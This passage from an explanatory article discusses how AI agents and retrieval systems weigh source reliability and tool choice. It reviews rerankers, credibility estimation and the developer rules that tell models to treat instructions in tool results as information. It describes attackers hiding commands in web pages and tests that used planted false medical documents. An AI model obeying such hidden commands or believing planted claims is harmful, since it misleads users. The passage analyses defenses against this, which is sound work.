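Another language model scores both relevance and trust, which here means the source's credibility. The reward gives relevance a weight of α and trust a weight of 1 − α, so the choice of α can change which source the router learns to prefer. Suppose an old health page scores 0.95 for relevance and 0.50 for trust, while a long drug label scores 0.80 and 0.95. The page earns the higher reward whenever α is above 0.75, so the router learns to prefer the label only if trust gets more than a quarter of the weight.

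The trained router scored 0.771 on a measure of how well the results were ranked, where 1 is ideal, compared with 0.594 for Amazon Nova Lite and 0.552 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap was widest on queries that seemed to suit a specialist but fell outside its expertise, where the router scored 0.918 and the other two scored 0.539 and 0.490. The router had learned from what each specialist returned, while the untrained models could use only the query.

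This supports the general idea of learning from results where to look. It is weaker evidence about trust, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the trust score from that of relevance. The score also comes from another model, so if that model overrates famous publishers, the router will learn to overrate them too. Several of the researchers work for Valyu AI, a company that sells search to AI developers.

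### Changing what reaches the agent

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and make part of the decision outside it. Blankenstein and colleagues did this for tool choice. A smaller model, Qwen3 14B, filters the list to the tools that can do the task, and the system then picks one of these at random. This cut the combined bias score from 0.380 to 0.094. Position bias fell from 0.422 to 0.079, and preference for particular tools from 0.338 to 0.108.

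Of the tools the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable for the job. It kept 89% of all suitable tools, but only 77% when just two were suitable. If the filter drops the most accurate tool, the agent can't use that tool.

Random choice works well when tools are interchangeable, and it is fair to their providers. When tools differ in accuracy, it would be better to keep the filter but replace the random choice with one based on measured accuracy. For a question about drug doses, the filter could find the tools that can answer it, and the system could then choose the one with the best record on such questions. The model's own preferences would matter as little as they do under random choice.

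For documents, the equivalent is to rank search results by reliability as well as relevance. Khan and colleagues cite an early framework for this by Hwang and colleagues (2024). Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested a very simple version in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

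A similarity score isn't a probability, and the researchers set the weights by hand. Multiplying the two would make sense if they were the chances that a document is relevant and true, as in the earlier foraging example. With these weights, a blog post needs a similarity score 1.9 times that of a research paper to rank above it. This is close to sorting by type of source, which would be wrong for a question about what stopping citalopram feels like.

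The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72% on a collection of 120 health documents. But the researchers counted any document on the right topic as relevant, so this doesn't show that the results were more accurate. The better test used ten planted documents with false medical claims, all carrying low-rated labels. Their share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. Documents with falsely upgraded labels were even harder to keep out. All of these figures are rough because there were only ten questions.

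Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also adjusted the weights after each question, using the known correct labels as feedback. After ten questions, the weight for peer-reviewed research had reached the maximum of 1, while the weights for blogs and user posts hadn't changed because none of these sources had reached the top five. A low starting weight can therefore prevent a source's weight from ever rising. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a design that partly avoids this problem. The system picks sources at random in proportion to how useful they have been and updates their scores after each answer, so it still occasionally uses a source with a low score.

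Any such system needs a source of feedback. *CrEst* (2025) estimates a document's credibility without human labels, by measuring how well it agrees with the other documents. This works if the documents are independent and their errors are scattered, but it can fail when some are copies. In the earlier example of five pages that copied 60 mg and two independent pages that gave 40 mg, each copy agrees with four of the other six pages, and each independent page agrees with only one. A simple count of agreement would rate the copies as the most credible, although the evidence favors 40 mg.

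For a narrow and important subject such as drug doses, it may be easier to check each tool's answers directly and have the system choose the tool based on those checks. The agent would still have to read the chosen tool's answer correctly, but it would no longer have to guess which tool to trust.

### Developers' written rules

Companies also publish general rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Its core is a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this gives each instruction a level of authority so that the model can resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users.

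OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool results the least authority. The first version, from 2024, told models to assume that tool outputs contain untrusted data and to treat any instructions in them "as information rather than instructions", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that a later version also ranks untrusted data last and has the model ignore it by default.

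Such rules mainly exist to stop an attacker from taking control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. They cover who may give the agent orders, which is separate from whether a source is reliable. An agent that refuses a page's commands must still consider the page's claims, or it would have no reason to search, and a rule about commands doesn't help it decide which claims to believe.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes the same distinction. It tells Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders. It also says that Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be skeptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites.

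That target is based on reliability, which is sensible but limited. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents often accepted wrong numbers from a faulty code executor even when they had worked out the right ones in their own reasoning. The principle also leaves the agent to decide which websites are unreliable. The page that gives 60 mg as the maximum dose of citalopram may belong to a reputable publisher that hasn't updated it since 2010.
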